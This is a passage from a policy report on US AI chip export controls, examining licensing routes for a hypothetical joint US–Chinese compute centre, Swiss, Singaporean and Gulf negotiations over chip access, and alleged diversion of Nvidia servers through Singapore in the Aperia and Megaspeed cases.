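The centre's 5,000 H100-equivalents, or about 79 million TPP, would have been nearly three times the annual limit for small orders. But the limit reset each January, so the centre could have bought 1,700 in each of 2025, 2026 and 2027, for a total of 5,100, without a licence. It would only have had to certify each year that it was within the limit and would not pass the chips to prohibited users. To buy all 5,000 at once, it would have needed a licence for about a tenth of the Swiss allocation. BIS and the other reviewing agencies would have decided on the application, with a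 presumption of approval while the allocation lasted. The centre would have had to supply a purchase order and accept any conditions in the licence.

Neither route automatically imposed the conditions on Chinese money, staff or equipment. The EAR still did not cover remote use of chips, so the centre could probably have given most Chinese scientists accounts too.

A cluster of 60,000 chips, or 949 million TPP, exceeded the entire Swiss allocation. Adding three years of small orders to the allocation would have brought the total to only about 55,000 chips. Bern could have given Washington assurances to get the allocation doubled, but the centre would then have taken three-fifths of everything that Swiss buyers could license until 2027. Alternatively, the centre could have become a national validated end user, whose allowance reached 60,000 chips in the second quarter of 2025. The review committee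 would have decided on its application, and the centre would have had to accept all the conditions above. Any contractor running the machines would have needed the same status. Both routes required an understanding between the Swiss and American governments.

National status would have been difficult for a centre that the United States and China founded together. If Beijing appointed part of the board or paid part of the budget, the committee could have refused it because of foreign influence. A scientist from a Chinese government laboratory could not have entered the server room alone. A Swiss foundation without Chinese members might have avoided some of these problems by owning the machines and selling computing time to the joint centre. Chinese scientists could then have tested models remotely, although the foundation would have had to name the centre as a customer and keep Chinese military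 and intelligence bodies off the machines. The centre would still have needed BIS's permission to train the most advanced models. This was a serious restriction, because 60,000 H100s running at 40% of their advertised speed can perform 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks.

No single owner based in Switzerland could have had 400,000 H100-equivalents (6.3 billion TPP), because national status stopped at 320,000. An American cloud company with universal status could have installed all 400,000 and rented them to the centre, but under the 7% limit it would have needed at least 5.7 million worldwide, probably more than any company owned when the rule came out. The centre could also have owned 320,000 and rented the other 80,000 from an American cloud company with at least 1.14 million worldwide. The centre and the cloud company would then both have needed validated status, the cloud company would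 have had to notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to the new site, and the centre would have depended on it for a fifth of its computing power.

The same centre in Dublin could have bought all 400,000 chips by signing the certificate for favoured countries. It could not have let Chinese developers train the most advanced models on those chips, but it could have run tests for those developers.

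### The case for limits everywhere

BIS first argued that any export of advanced models or chips increases the risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is trustworthy and the country is an ally. The rule was aimed at large clusters, so small buyers could carry on as before, and people everywhere could still use the best models over the internet. BIS also thought that a staged release would give researchers time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards before the largest clusters spread around the world.

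The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute in Washington, saw the rule as a compromise. The government wanted the world to build on American technology, but with the United States and its closest allies keeping physical control over the means of developing the most capable systems. The quotas gave the government leverage, since foreign operators could get more chips by adopting American security standards.

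In May 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) gave perhaps the best argument for covering every country. BIS had extended its controls to Central Asia and the Middle East in 2023, partly because it feared diversion to China, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. Controls on Southeast Asia would probably move the smuggling again, perhaps to India or Latin America. Officials who tired of chasing it might return to a simpler system like the three tiers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) also supported the rule's main aims and warned that even a short pause in controls could lead to a rush of stockpiling and smuggling.

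These arguments justify licences and reports for large orders everywhere. They are weaker grounds for a fixed ceiling on a country like Switzerland, where BIS could have used inspections to prevent diversion. The ceiling makes more sense as a way to keep frontier training in the United States and a few partner countries. This is a bigger problem for a neutral host than the fear of smuggling, because the host cannot change that aim by improving its security. Even an operator that met every condition needed special permission to train a frontier model in Zurich.

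### Objections from industry and policy analysts

Nvidia attacked the rule as soon as the White House announced it. Ned Finkle, the company's vice president of government affairs, called it "unprecedented and misguided" and a threat to innovation and economic growth. Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order* also reported the response of Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, who defended the policy and said it would protect national security without stifling innovation or American leadership. Nvidia had an obvious interest in selling more chips, but some of its complaints were specific enough to check.

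Global Times' *US chip giant Nvidia criticizes new US rule* (2025) quotes Nvidia's objection that the rule covered technology already found in gaming computers. This was technically true. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,300, above the threshold of 4,800. However, the rule let exporters send chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres to any country outside the embargoed group without a licence, so shops in middle-tier countries such as Switzerland could have kept selling the card.

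Nvidia also complained of a "200+ page regulatory morass, drafted in secret", according to CRN Asia's *NVIDIA believes AI Diffusion ruling is misguided*. BIS had issued the rule without first publishing a proposal for comment, which the law allowed. It asked for comments afterwards, receiving 67 according to the Federal Register, and delayed compliance for 120 days. The charge of complexity is harder to answer, because CNAS made a similar point while supporting the rule's aims. It urged the government not to write rules it lacked the capacity to enforce, and noted that the complexity had worried America's partners.

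Cloud companies objected mainly to the limits on their foreign data centres. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, argued in January 2025 that the rule would hand much of the world market to Chinese competitors. In February Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to remove the quotas for middle-tier countries, arguing that customers there would doubt they could get enough American technology and would look to China. The rule's defenders could answer that it gave large American cloud companies better terms than their local rivals. A universal validated end user needed only one approval, and its 7% limit grew with the company, while a Swiss operator needed separate approval for each country and had a fixed ceiling. This answer is fairly good for Microsoft but weaker for a company like Oracle, whose foreign plans were large compared with its existing capacity,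 and it does not resolve middle-tier customers' doubts about supply.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told BIS in a public comment that American success depends on spreading AI models as widely as possible, since developers learn from how people around the world use them. But BIS restricted neither online access to models nor models with published weights, so developers could still have collected most of this information. The limits on chips would have mattered more where customers needed servers nearby, for example because local law required data to stay in the country.

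The Diplomat objected that AI was becoming the main source of economic and military power, so the rule would create a two-tier world in which a small group of countries dominated the rest. It also argued that the rule would probably backfire. BIS answered that middle-tier countries could build anything short of the frontier and use the rest over the internet. That may be enough for a hospital or a bank, but it would not be enough for a laboratory that wanted to test models independently of the companies that made them.

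*The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas 2025), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, raises the possibility that middle-tier states might form a bloc and find a "Third Way" instead of choosing between American and Chinese technology. They had some reason to do so, since the rule treated them alike and together they were a large market. But a bloc would still have needed chips, and in 2025 the main alternative to American designs came from Chinese companies that could not meet demand at home. The middle-tier states also had little in common beyond their place in the rule. Each could double its allocation by making a separate agreement with Washington, which gave it a reason not to wait for the others.

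## Switzerland, Singapore and the Gulf states negotiate for chips, January 2025 to October 2026

Before the diffusion rule, buyers in Switzerland and Singapore could import advanced chips without a US licence, and their governments wanted to keep it that way. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia had needed licences since October 2023, and they wanted chips for some of the largest data centres in the world. The rule put all four states in its middle tier, with the same country allocation, but they asked Washington for different things and had different things to offer in return.

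### The Swiss reaction to the middle tier

Guy Parmelin, the Swiss economics minister, told the newspaper NZZ am Sonntag in early 2025 that the American categories were hard to understand. He wondered whether Washington had security concerns or wanted "to slow down development in Switzerland", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance*. The newspaper also asked him whether the United States had first listed Switzerland as trustworthy and then removed it. Digitec's *Fewer AI chips for Switzerland* reports that Parmelin avoided several such questions and referred to ongoing talks.

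Parmelin argued that the limits would also hurt the United States. ETH Zurich, one of the two federal institutes of technology, relies heavily on Nvidia's chips, and he said that its research leads to innovations that matter to Americans. The State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO) began studying the rule's effects and pointed out that Google and other American companies run research centres in Switzerland. Rahul Sahgal, the head of the Swiss-American Chamber of Commerce, thought such companies might invest less if Swiss institutes ran short of chips.

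The other federal institute, EPFL in Lausanne, was already estimating its needs for the next five years. Marcel Salathé, co-director of its AI Center, told Swissinfo that it could not plan without knowing whether suppliers could fill its orders. DeepSeek had just shown that developers could get more out of each chip, but Salathé expected this to increase demand for chips, because people would find more uses for cheaper AI.

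The national supercomputing centre in Lugano had enough chips for the time being, but its associate director, Maria Grazia Giuffreda, was thinking of an upgrade between 2028 and 2032. The rule set allocations only up to 2027, and she worried that BIS would continue them. If it had kept them at the same level, an upgrade would have been difficult. Nvidia's GB300 processors have nearly four times the total processing performance (TPP) of an H100, and replacing the 10,752 units in the Alps system one for one with GB300s would have used about four-fifths of the Swiss allocation.

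CH++, an association that promotes science and technology, put Switzerland's allocation at about 16,500 chips a year in its statement *U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips Severely Restrict Switzerland's AI Potential*. This is an average, since the rule allowed about 50,000 H100-equivalents over three years. Swissinfo mistakenly gave 16,500 as the three-year total. CH++ calculated that the 20 largest Swiss companies would use 60% of a year's allocation if they took 500 chips each. However, an order for 500 H100s was well within the exception for small orders, which did not count towards the allocation. CH++ also wrote that almost all other European countries were in the top tier, but 17 of the European Union's 27 members were in the middle tier with Switzerland.

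Its comparison with Elon Musk's planned cluster of a million chips, 20 times the Swiss allocation, is more convincing because the rule targeted large clusters.

CH++ called for diplomacy, and the government also hired lobbyists. In April 2025 its economic secretariat, SECO, confirmed that it had engaged the American law firm Akin Gump to help Switzerland get full access to AI chips, as Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips* reports. The contract became public because US law requires lobbyists to report their foreign clients. It reportedly also covered lobbying against the 31% tariff that President Trump had just announced on Swiss goods. From then on, Switzerland was negotiating with the Trump administration over both chips and tariffs, and the tariffs were a much more urgent problem for its exporters.

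### Singapore's response

Singapore's ministers complained less in public. In February 2025 Tan See Leng, the second minister for trade and industry, told parliament that Singapore had no duty to enforce export controls that another country had adopted on its own. But he said the government would not condone companies using their connection with Singapore to evade such controls, and expected them to operate transparently.

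Tan was mainly answering suspicions that Chinese buyers were getting Nvidia's chips through Singapore. Nvidia had been billing customers in Singapore for about a fifth of its revenue. Tan said that products physically delivered there accounted for less than 1%, and that international companies often pay through a Singapore office for goods they use elsewhere. This explains the gap but doesn't show where all the other chips went.

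In May 2025 Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said that Singapore was talking with the United States about access to advanced AI chips and tariffs on medicines. Like Switzerland, Singapore raised chips as part of a wider trade negotiation.

### Possible reasons for leaving them out

The United States did not explain why it placed particular countries in the middle tier. BIS named only the general qualities it looked for in the 18 partners, such as measures against diversion. Parmelin's questions therefore had no official answer, and each of the common explanations fits some countries better than others.

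| Explanation | Middle-tier countries that fit | Countries that do not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Switzerland, Austria | Ireland (neutral, top tier) |
| No alliance with the United States | Switzerland, Singapore, Austria | Poland, Portugal and Greece (NATO members, middle tier) |
| Outside the multilateral export control groups | Singapore | Switzerland (in all four groups, middle tier); Taiwan (in none, top tier) |
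| Large transit trade | Singapore, UAE | Netherlands (top tier) |

Transit trade explains Singapore's treatment under the rule fairly well. Its port and airport handle huge volumes of electronics bound for other countries, and there were already reports of diversion in Southeast Asia when BIS wrote the rule. The Netherlands also has a large transit trade, but it had restricted its own exports of chipmaking machines at Washington's request, and Singapore had nothing similar to offer.

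Switzerland's exclusion from the top tier is harder to explain. It belongs to the four main groups in which states coordinate controls on weapons-related and dual-use goods. BIS's general country list puts it in Country Group A:5, with America's closest export control partners, while Singapore is in the next group, A:6. Switzerland's free trade agreement with China does not explain the exclusion either, because Australia, New Zealand and South Korea have such agreements too and were in the top tier.

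BIS may have had no particular reason to leave Switzerland out. The middle tier was the default, so BIS needed a reason only to admit a country to the top tier. It may have chosen a small group of states whose help it needed or whose chip policy it already knew well. The Swiss Federal Council's *Rapport sur la politique économique extérieure 2025* (2026) describes the export controls as a means for Washington to keep hold of key technologies in its struggle with China for global supremacy. On this view, neutrality gave Washington no reason to make an exception for Switzerland, though it did not count against the country either.

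### The decision of 13 May 2025

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that BIS would not enforce the diffusion rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, promised to share American AI with trusted foreign countries while keeping it from adversaries.

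The third reason was close to what Parmelin had been arguing, but there is little sign that Swiss lobbying led to the decision. Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft had criticized the rule, and President Trump landed in Riyadh on the day of the decision to announce investments and technology agreements. The rule's country allocations would have made large sales to the Gulf difficult. The decision helped every middle-tier country, whether or not it had hired lobbyists.

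Kessler's promise did not specify which countries counted as trusted. In its December 2025 newsletter, the Swiss-American Chamber of Commerce described the rule as rescinded and noted that the promised replacement had not appeared (Swiss AmCham, 2025). In fact, the rule was still in the regulations, although BIS was not enforcing it. A Swiss buyer with no Chinese parent could import as many chips as before January 2025, but this depended on an announcement that BIS could have reversed.

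### Swiss export controls and the trade talks

Switzerland had meanwhile tightened its own controls. Baker McKenzie (2025), a law firm, reports that the government extended its list of controlled dual-use goods from 1 May 2025, mainly to cover quantum computing, advanced semiconductor manufacturing, AI and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). The United States and three of Switzerland's neighbours, Germany, France and Italy, had already put new controls on such technologies in 2024, according to the Swiss Federal Council's report on that year.

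These controls help Switzerland argue that it is a safe place for chips, since its authorities can stop listed goods from leaving. But they operate under Swiss law, and BIS did not promise to relax its own requirements in exchange. Switzerland aligns its export controls mainly with Europe's. In July 2026 the Swiss Federal Council (2026) extended its export control exemptions to every state in the European Economic Area (EEA), which includes the EU, on the grounds that they all follow the same principles.

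Switzerland's talks with Washington were mostly about tariffs. The United States announced a 31% tariff in April 2025 and suspended it a few days later. By July, negotiators had agreed on a declaration of intent, but Trump rejected it because he thought it did too little about the American trade deficit. In August he imposed an additional tariff of 39%, compared with 15% for the European Union. The two governments published a joint statement on 14 November, and the United States later lowered the rate to 15%, retroactive to that day.

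The White House's *Joint Statement on a Framework for a United States – Switzerland – Liechtenstein Agreement* (2025) says in a short section on economic security that the parties "intend to strengthen existing cooperation with regard to U.S. export controls and sanctions". Switzerland and Liechtenstein also intend to cooperate with the United States on screening foreign investments, and Switzerland intends to encourage at least $200 billion of investment in the United States over five years. The statement does not promise Switzerland access to AI chips, and it mentions semiconductors only in connection with tariffs on Swiss exports. It also says that it is not legally binding.

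Three weeks later the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, adopted a draft mandate for negotiating a binding agreement. The *Draft negotiating mandate for a trade agreement with the USA* (2025) refers to building on existing cooperation on "investment and export controls and sanctions" but, unlike the joint statement, does not refer specifically to American controls. It adds that Swiss sovereignty and neutrality "remain intact" and that Switzerland should keep its room for manoeuvre, including with other important trading partners. China is one of them, and Swiss and Chinese officials held three rounds of talks in 2025 on updating their free trade agreement.

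This resembles the bargain of 1951, when Switzerland limited its exports at American request but described the limits as its own. The main difference is that the government kept the 1951 bargain secret, but in 2025 it published the text and consulted parliament. The Swiss business federation economiesuisse (2025) reports that the National Council's foreign affairs committee approved the mandate by 17 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions.

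Switzerland and the United States had hoped to conclude their trade agreement by March 2026. On 20 February the US Supreme Court ruled on the emergency powers law that Trump had used for his tariffs, and the United States introduced a new base tariff. The Swiss Federal Council announced in *Negotiations on a trade agreement between Switzerland and the USA to continue* (2026) that Switzerland would keep negotiating anyway. In March the United States opened two investigations into Swiss trade. According to the Council's *US additional tariffs* (2026), one concerned industrial overcapacity and the other imports of goods made with forced labour. The Swiss government strongly rejected the forced labour allegations but continued the talks.

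Parmelin, by then also Switzerland's president for the year, visited Washington at the end of June. He gave the US Trade Representative a statement on how Switzerland would carry out its side of the joint statement, for instance by recognising American standards for cars and medical devices. Hubacher (2026) reports in *«Ziemlich autoritäre Herangehensweise»* that Swiss members of parliament felt bypassed and criticised the government for making concessions without getting anything in return.

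On 24 July the United States imposed a tariff of 12.5% on Swiss goods over the forced labour allegations. economiesuisse's *News ticker* notes that this was within the 15% ceiling in the joint statement, but that the other investigation could lead to further tariffs. Its entries up to 23 September record no binding agreement. Switzerland's promise to cooperate on American export controls therefore remained a statement of intent, and the United States had made no commitment on chips.

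### The Swiss neutrality debate of 2026

Swiss officials have often presented neutrality as an advantage in AI. Swissinfo's *Why China's approach to AI intrigues Switzerland* describes the country's ambition to become a bridge between East and West. *Strategic Choices for Switzerland in the US-China Competition*, a 2023 scholarly chapter, places Swiss foreign policy in the "hedging zone", where a state avoids committing fully to either power. Hedging is reasonable for a country that trades heavily with both, but it is harder in computing than in most other fields. Ibrahim (2025), in *Switzerland's uphill climb to AI sovereignty*, found that Switzerland had spent millions to reduce its dependence on American technology companies, but many people still thought real independence was out of reach.

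In 2026 the debate turned to what companies do on Swiss soil. *Google's business dealings with Israel* (Gajardo and Fichter, 2026) reported that Google supplies Israel with cloud services that were partly developed in Switzerland and may also serve military purposes. The Hague Conventions let a neutral state leave private telegraph and telephone lines on its territory open to countries at war, as long as it treats both sides equally. If lawyers extended this rule to cloud computing, Switzerland could probably let a company or a laboratory serve both sides in a war.

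Zhang (2026), in *In AI arms race, Swiss neutrality is double-edged sword*, describes Switzerland as a technology hub with a high density of AI researchers. Zhang reports that Google, Anthropic and many start-ups were interested in the country despite fears that its military neutrality would restrict their access to lucrative foreign defence markets. This drawback would matter less to a testing laboratory that served both rivals, because it would have little use for those markets.

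Voters then had to decide whether to write "perpetual and armed" neutrality into the constitution, as proposed in a popular initiative launched by the group Pro Suisse and members of the right-wing Swiss People's Party. The initiative would have banned cooperation with military alliances unless Switzerland was under attack or about to be attacked. It would also have banned sanctions against countries at war, except for UN sanctions and measures to prevent sanctions from being circumvented.

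The Swiss government opposed the initiative in an official paper, arguing that a rigid definition would make neutrality slow to adapt, restrict defence cooperation and raise doubts about Switzerland's reliability as an arms supplier. On 27 September 2026, 70.1% of voters and every canton rejected the proposal, according to Le News' *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security* (2026). Ignazio Cassis, the foreign minister, said the result was not a vote against neutrality. He said the result would let Switzerland keep deciding on economic sanctions case by case and working with partners where this improved its security, Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026) reports.

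The initiative would probably have had little effect on chips in peacetime, because it banned sanctions only against countries at war, and the United States and China were not at war. Even in a war, its exception for circumvention might have allowed controls on re-exports. Its defeat matters more for how the two countries see Switzerland. The United States can expect the Swiss government to remain free to cooperate on export controls. China has less assurance than a strict constitutional rule would have given it, and might ask for guarantees in the treaty or contract that sets up a joint laboratory.

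### Singapore joins Pax Silica

Singapore had fewer formal commitments to protect. Its Strategic Goods (Control) Act lets customs officers require permits for the export, transhipment and transit of listed goods and investigate false statements about the final user. The list follows those of the multilateral export control groups, though Singapore is not a member. The government also warned companies to take account of other countries' controls and cooperated with American officials in particular cases. It did not adopt American export law as a whole, which Tan had said Singapore had no obligation to enforce.

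On 12 December 2025 Singapore signed the declaration of Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom were also among the first to sign. Qatar and the UAE followed in January 2026 and India in February. Switzerland was not a founding signatory.

The signatories agreed to reduce excessive dependence on particular suppliers, invest together and protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. The declaration is a political statement and gives members neither a quota of chips nor an exemption from US licences. Singapore could sign it without joining a military alliance, but the group's purpose is clearly to reduce dependence on China. A joint US–Chinese institution in Singapore would have to persuade Beijing that Singapore's membership did not affect how the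 machines were run.

### The Gulf agreements

The UAE and Saudi Arabia made much larger and more specific deals. During Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced plans for a five-gigawatt data centre campus. G42, an AI company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, would build it, and American companies would operate much of it. Press reports described a preliminary agreement under which the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. About a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres in the country.

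In return, the UAE promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to protect American technology from diversion. It also agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Saudi Arabia offered mainly investment, and in November 2025 it raised its pledge to almost $1 trillion.

The first licences covered much smaller quantities than those announced in May. In September 2025 the Commerce Department allowed Microsoft to ship chips equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s to the UAE. In November it authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. The table converts these figures to H100-equivalents using the legal measure of chip power, so the results are approximate.

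| Buyer or country | Amount | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, preliminary agreement of May 2025 | 500,000 chips a year | At least 500,000 a year |
| Microsoft in the UAE, September 2025 | 60,400 A100-equivalents | 19,000 |
| G42, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s | 130,000 |
| Humain, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s | 130,000 |
| Switzerland's allocation under the diffusion rule | 790 million TPP for 2025–2027 | 50,000 |

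Each of the two Gulf companies received permission for more than twice the computing power that the diffusion rule would have allowed all licensed Swiss buyers over three years. By then BIS was not enforcing the rule, so Swiss buyers faced no ceiling. The Gulf companies still needed individual permission under the 2023 licence requirement.

The Commerce Department said both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but it did not publish the full conditions. G42 had begun cutting its Chinese ties well before the approval. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company could not work with both sides and was phasing out Chinese hardware. Two months later G42 said its investment arm had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an agreement backed by security assurances to both governments.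 Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, has said his company will not buy Huawei equipment.

These limits applied to the companies and their data centres. The UAE and Saudi Arabia kept their trade with China, and Chinese cloud companies continued to operate in both countries. Critics in Congress saw this as a risk, since chips or computing time might still reach Chinese users. Washington thus did not demand that a whole country break with China before it approved large exports, but it was much stricter about the organisations that would hold the chips.

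### Access with and without alignment

Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) describes Washington and large American technology companies as trying to force other countries to choose between American and Chinese AI. Governments that chose the American side hoped for a reliable supply. The UAE is the best evidence for this view. G42 would almost certainly not have received its licence if it had kept its Chinese hardware and investments, and the approvals came only after the UAE government made promises about security and money.

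Southeast Asia provides evidence that commitments to the United States do not guarantee continued access to chips. Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025, and less than a year later BIS introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going there. Malaysia had offered more. From July 2025 it required a permit for exporting or transhipping American AI chips, and in October it signed a trade agreement that committed it to align with US export controls. It too became subject to the new requirement. BIS may have judged that the risk of diversion outweighed these promises, and both countries might have received worse terms without them.

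Switzerland, which had promised less, could still import chips without a licence. Its location and trade probably explain this better than negotiating skill, since few people have accused Swiss companies of sending large numbers of chips to China. A government can limit diversion by inspecting data centres and checking buyers, but a country on a major trading route will still be more exposed to it.

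The effect on neutrality is clearer for a data centre than for its host country. The UAE can trade with China and still host American chips, but a Chinese developer would probably not be allowed to run its models on G42's licensed machines. The host of a joint laboratory can have close ties with the United States or China, provided that scientists from both countries can use the laboratory's cluster. In October 2026 a laboratory in Zurich was in some ways better placed to meet this requirement than one in Abu Dhabi, because it could buy chips without accepting conditions like G42's. But it had no American promise that the supply would continue.

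## Chips diverted through Singapore, 2024 to 2026

Customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year ending in January 2025, second only to the United States. But Singapore's government said that only about 1% of Nvidia's chips physically came to the country, according to Reuters' *One more individual with AI chip fraud charged*. The difference drew attention in Washington because DeepSeek had just released R1, and American officials suspected that DeepSeek had obtained banned chips through intermediaries in Singapore. Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that DeepSeek had done so.

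### Where Nvidia sent the invoice

Nvidia sorted its revenue by customers' billing location. Revenue billed to Singapore rose from $2.3 billion to $23.7 billion in two years, according to *Singapore charges three with fraud in cases reportedly linked to smuggling* (Lionel Lim, 2025). Nvidia said that almost all the products billed there were shipped elsewhere, and that shipments to customers in Singapore made up only 2% of its revenue. Singapore's trade minister, Tan See Leng, had put physical deliveries at less than 1%. The two figures may use different periods or definitions, but both are far below the 18% of revenue billed to Singapore.

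An ordinary purchase could appear under Singapore in Nvidia's accounts even though no chip entered the country. For example, a cloud company with a regional office in Singapore might order chips for a data centre in Tokyo. The invoice would go to Singapore, and the chips would go from Taiwan to Japan.

The size of the gap between billing and delivery is a reason to doubt that smuggling explains much of it. The gap was worth over $20 billion, enough to buy roughly 700,000 data-centre chips at about $30,000 each. The best-known estimate of chips smuggled into China in 2024, by all routes, is about 140,000.

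But the figures don't rule out diversion either, and they probably miss some of the servers that Singapore's police were looking for. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers such as the American companies Dell and Super Micro, which then sell the finished machines. If a trader in Singapore buys a server from Dell, Nvidia's accounts may show only a sale to Dell. And if the trader sends the server on to Malaysia, its chips don't count as installed in Singapore.

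Nvidia has since changed how it classifies revenue by country. For the 2026 financial year it used the location of its customers' headquarters, and the United States, Taiwan and China together made up 98% of revenue. Singapore's share therefore fell from 18% to at most 2%, regardless of any change in shipping routes.

### The server fraud case

Singapore's police acted on an anonymous tip about servers that might contain Nvidia chips and were going to Malaysia and possibly further. On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers raided more than 20 locations and arrested nine people. The next day, prosecutors charged three men with fraud. Two were the chief executive and the chief operating officer of Aperia Cloud Services, a Singapore technology company, and the third was a Chinese national who controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life.

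K. Shanmugam, the minister for home affairs and law, described the case to reporters on 3 March. Dell and Super Micro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them to Malaysia. Shanmugam did not know whether the servers had stayed there, and had asked the Malaysian and American authorities for information. *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, 2025) reports that he did not connect the case to DeepSeek or to any Chinese buyer.

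Three days later, prosecutors brought new charges accusing the two Aperia executives of defrauding Super Micro as well as Dell, according to Chua (2025), *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*. Investigators had seized 42 phones and computers and were tracing bank transfers.

At a hearing on 13 March, the prosecution said the alleged offences involved more than US$390 million. Chambers and Partners' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips* attributes about US$250 million of that to the charges against the Aperia executives. These sums measure the transactions in which the accused allegedly lied to suppliers, not how many chips reached China, which the prosecution had not established.

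On 2 April 2026 prosecutors charged a fourth person, Aperia's chief financial officer, with conspiring to mislead Dell about who would use its servers. On 1 July police announced charges against Luxuriate Your Life and three companies in the Aperia group. By then prosecutors had also named a third supplier, Asus of Taiwan. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reports that the alleged conspiracy ran from November 2023 to February 2025. Police seized about S$1 million from bank accounts and barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million.

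Aperia's former chief executive allegedly spent more than S$38 million of criminal proceeds on that house. By 6 July he faced 11 charges, and on that day prosecutors also charged the three Aperia companies. According to *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026), his lawyers said that he and the companies would contest all the charges. The lawyers described the transactions as commercial deals that had to comply with the rules of several countries at a time of "regulatory flux".

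On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, who held senior posts at two companies that had allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. He faces 41 charges, one for each transaction. The police say he had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. Prosecutors had by then charged five people and six companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). None had been convicted.

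A standard Nvidia server holds eight chips, so 917 of them would hold about 7,300. That is 23 times as many as in ASPIRE 2A+, the AI system at Singapore's national supercomputing centre, and about two-thirds as many as in Switzerland's Alps supercomputer. This estimate is only a rough guide to scale, because the police have said only that servers in the case may contain Nvidia chips.

### Why prosecutors charged fraud

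An American server maker can break US law by supplying the wrong customer, so it asks the buyer to declare the final user. Singapore prosecutors say the accused gave false answers. In Singapore, such a false statement can be a crime against the supplier whatever the goods are, punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

Singapore does not prosecute breaches of American export law as such. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told parliament in February 2025 that the country enforces multilaterally agreed export controls, but the American performance limits for AI chips are not among them. A company that wrongly declares where its goods are going may still commit an offence under Singapore's customs law.

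Charging fraud makes the prosecutors' task easier in one respect, because they have to show that the accused lied about who would use the servers but not that any server reached China. Neither a conviction nor an acquittal would therefore establish where the servers ended up. However, a company that told its supplier the truth and then sent chips somewhere that US law forbids might commit no fraud in Singapore.

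In April 2025 Singapore Customs repeated the government's warning to companies in a circular on exports of advanced chips and AI technology. Fraud charges give that warning some force while letting the government say that it applies only its own law. As a non-aligned state, Singapore benefits diplomatically because it can act against conduct that worries Washington without formally joining the American embargo on China.

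### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a cloud computing company incorporated in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across Southeast Asia, according to *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026). In October 2025 it became public that American authorities were investigating whether the company had helped Chinese customers obtain restricted chips.

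If Megaspeed had sent controlled chips to China without a licence, this would have been diversion and a breach of US law, but it could generally have kept the chips in Malaysia and lawfully rented them to Chinese companies over a network. Garekar notes that until the United States acted in November 2026, such data centres could legally provide computing power to companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

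A Chinese developer's use of Megaspeed's machines is therefore not evidence of diversion. An investigator would check whether the chips Megaspeed bought are still in its data centres. The company's ownership also matters, because the headquarters test would apply if its ultimate parent were Chinese.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), the company says it cooperated with American inspections and has hired a US law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips. A reliable count could answer much of the question of whether chips were diverted, but it would not show what Chinese customers had done with the machines.

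### Two investigations of one company

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after monitoring for possible chip diversion turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and the following month Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department later took over the lead in a criminal investigation, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

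The handover is disputed. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, recounts a New York Times claim that Commerce halted its own investigation in 2025 after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators. He reportedly told them that senior Commerce officials had agreed to this. Commerce officials replied that these senior officials had neither told investigators to share information with Nvidia nor interfered.

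Singapore had started its own investigation in February 2025, at the same time as the server fraud case. It suspected that Megaspeed and other companies had made false declarations when buying servers. The servers passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market, and police wanted to know whether they had gone on to another country. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) gives the government's account.

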